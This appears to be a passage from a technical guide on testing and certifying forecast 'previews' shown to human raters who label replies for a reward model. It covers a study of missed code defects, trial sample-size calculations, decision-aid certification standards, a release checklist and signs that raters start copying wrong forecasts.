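Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but their confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, while their average confidence fell from 4.17 to 4.09.

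Whether people did extra checks was no better a guide. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but those checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35. One program was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A person could discover this by testing a charge with an equal refund, but not by rerunning the supplied example. Similarly, a log can record that a rater opened the preview's source line, but not whether the rater thought about the shop's email.

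Time spent was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. If a developer wants one self-report, the best candidate is each rater's rating of how thoroughly they checked, compared with that rater's usual rating. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful.

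### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose raters without a preview match the reference answer 70% of the time, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. With the usual 5% significance threshold, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

judgments. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

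This formula assumes independent judgments, but 40 judgments from one rater are not independent, because some raters are consistently better than others. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from such lasting differences between raters. With $m$ judgments per rater, the developer has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 39 \times 0.05 = 2.95$$

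if $\rho$ is 0.05. That makes about 3,700 judgments from 92 raters in each arm, or 276 raters in all. Getting more work from each rater doesn't help much. With 200 judgments each instead of 40, the trial would still need about 68 raters per arm. The correlation itself matters more, since a value of 0.10 would raise the number from 92 to 153. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of it.

The calculation covers one comparison between two arms. To compare both preview arms with the no-preview arm and keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the developer needs about 112 raters per arm.

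The test also needs enough different items, because a preview will help more on some than on others. Suppose its effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the result has to hold for new items, testing only 40 cuts the chance of detecting the five-point rise from 80% to about 55%. With 400 items, the chance is about 77%. The wide range between the programming tasks suggests that this variation can be large.

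Even a trial of this size has limited power to detect harm from wrong forecasts. If one item in five has a wrong forecast, each rater judges only eight such items. The trial then has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 8 points but could easily miss a loss of 5, so a drop that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the preview is safe. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit.

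### How decision aids get tested and certified

People outside the design team should see the preview before a trial this expensive. *A systematic development process for patient decision aids* (Coulter, Stilwell and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps that experienced developers of decision aids share. After defining the decision and building a prototype, the developers run *alpha tests* with the patients and clinicians who are helping to develop the aid, revising it as they go. They then run *beta tests* in real conditions with people who had no part in developing it.

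In an alpha test of a preview, a few raters might think aloud while they use it. That would quickly reveal if one of them misreads "8 in 100" as eight outages at this one shop. The beta test should use ordinary raters at their normal pace and pay, because people take more care when a designer is sitting beside them.

Many decision aids skipped these steps. Coulter and colleagues examined 86 aids from the Cochrane review's trials. Only about half seemed to have been field-tested with patients, and 17% came with a description of how the developers had reviewed the medical evidence. Coulter and colleagues found no hard evidence that a systematic process produces a better aid, and they call their case for it pragmatic. The process can be slow, and one group needed two to three years for each of three web-based aids. They suggest that developers who produce many aids may not need to test each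 one after showing that their process works. Testing the process is the only practical approach for previews, because one template and one forecaster may produce thousands of them.

Certification adds an outside check. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes minimum standards that required an aid to score at least 3 out of 4 on every certification criterion, so excellent graphics couldn't make up for missing sources. The current standards, IPDAS 5.0, made two new criteria essential: using the best available evidence, and describing how future users helped with the design. According to Stacey and colleagues, the standards also require a publication date, full citations, an update policy and a clear statement of who paid for the aid.

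The same update moved the description of uncertainty from essential to desirable. For previews it should be essential, because their numbers may come from a model with little or no track record.

Disclosure of interests also needs adapting. *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* found no direct evidence on whether disclosure in these aids reduces biased decisions. A rater who reads that the forecaster and the judged system come from the same company can do little about it. It should help more if the person who approves the preview gains nothing from its launch.

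Developers of decision aids most often neglect keeping them up to date. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* rated 51 aids against the seven essential criteria that apply to every aid, and 24 met them all. While 96% presented benefits and harms in a balanced way, only 67% had an update policy. Some criteria are also easy to meet late in development. In *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid*, the developers had nearly finished their aid when the new checklist appeared, and needed only a few final edits to meet it. That may mean the aid was already good, but a checklist for previews should still require test results as well as documents.

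Washington State has certified decision aids since 2016. Under the Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, an expert panel reviews each aid, sometimes with help from an outside evidence centre, and the authority's medical director decides whether to certify it. Developers must report new information that could materially change the content, and the state can suspend the certificate of an outdated aid. Stacey and Volk point out that clinicians who use certified aids get stronger legal protection. The state forbids developers to suggest that certification means high quality, and a preview that passes a release check has likewise met only a minimum standard.

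### A release checklist

The developer should require every item on this list, as the 2013 medical standards did, instead of adding up a score.

| Requirement | Evidence to keep on file |
|---|---|
| A defined use | The kinds of question covered, and the written standard |
| A sound forecaster | Calibration on fresh records and on the current system's replies, with known errors listed |
| Independence | A description of everything the forecaster reads, showing that the judged system can't alter it |
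| Balanced content | The same outcomes and period for both replies, with omissions named |
| User testing | Results from raters outside the design team, including the share who read the counts correctly |
| A trial | A gain in accuracy of at least the size set beforehand, with an acceptable loss on wrong forecasts |
| Separate approval | The names of those who built, paid for and approved the preview, and what each stands to gain |
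| Upkeep | A named owner, a schedule of checks and a rule for stopping |

Stacey and Volk mention SUNDAE, a 26-item checklist for reporting studies of decision aids. It would need little change for writing up the preview trial.

### Signs of failure in live use

Raters may use a preview differently after a few thousand comparisons. The developer can detect this by mixing test items with reference answers into the ordinary work, including some with wrong forecasts. If 5% of 10,000 weekly comparisons are test items, raters will judge 500 test items a week. A fall in accuracy on these items from 75% to 70% would then be about twice the standard error, large enough to justify a closer look.

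Overall accuracy can hide the most serious problem. In this invented example, the forecast is right on 80% of the test items.

| Test items | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the forecast is right | 80% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy when the forecast is wrong | 55% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Choices that agree with the forecast | 73% | 85% |

Raters have started to copy the forecast. Overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a small majority of raters resisted wrong forecasts in month 1, and three-quarters followed them in month 3. The reward model will now learn the forecaster's mistakes because most raters repeat them.

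Experienced people take this kind of shortcut too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that one of their shortcuts was treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

Other warning signs are less specific:

- Raters spend less time on the preview screen. Practice also makes people faster, so this matters mainly when accuracy on wrong forecasts falls as well.
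- Almost nobody gives "something the forecast leaves out" as a reason any more, although engineers still find omissions.
- Replies with the most favourable previews do worse when engineers or real owners judge them.
- Raters' expectations move closer to the preview's numbers and further from the records.

A five-year certificate like Washington's would last far too long for a preview, because the forecaster or the judged system may change within weeks. The developer should repeat the full trial after a change to the format, the order of the screens or the way the forecaster works. After each round of training, a smaller check on the judged system's new replies is enough, unless it shows that the forecaster has become less accurate. The developer should run at least a pilot for a new topic or group of raters, because a preview that helps people who have never moved a website may only slow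 down experienced ones.

The developer can use a simple stopping rule: if most raters choose the worse reply when the forecast is wrong, label collection stops until the preview is fixed. Storing the preview's version number with every label lets the developer find and remove labels collected with a faulty version.
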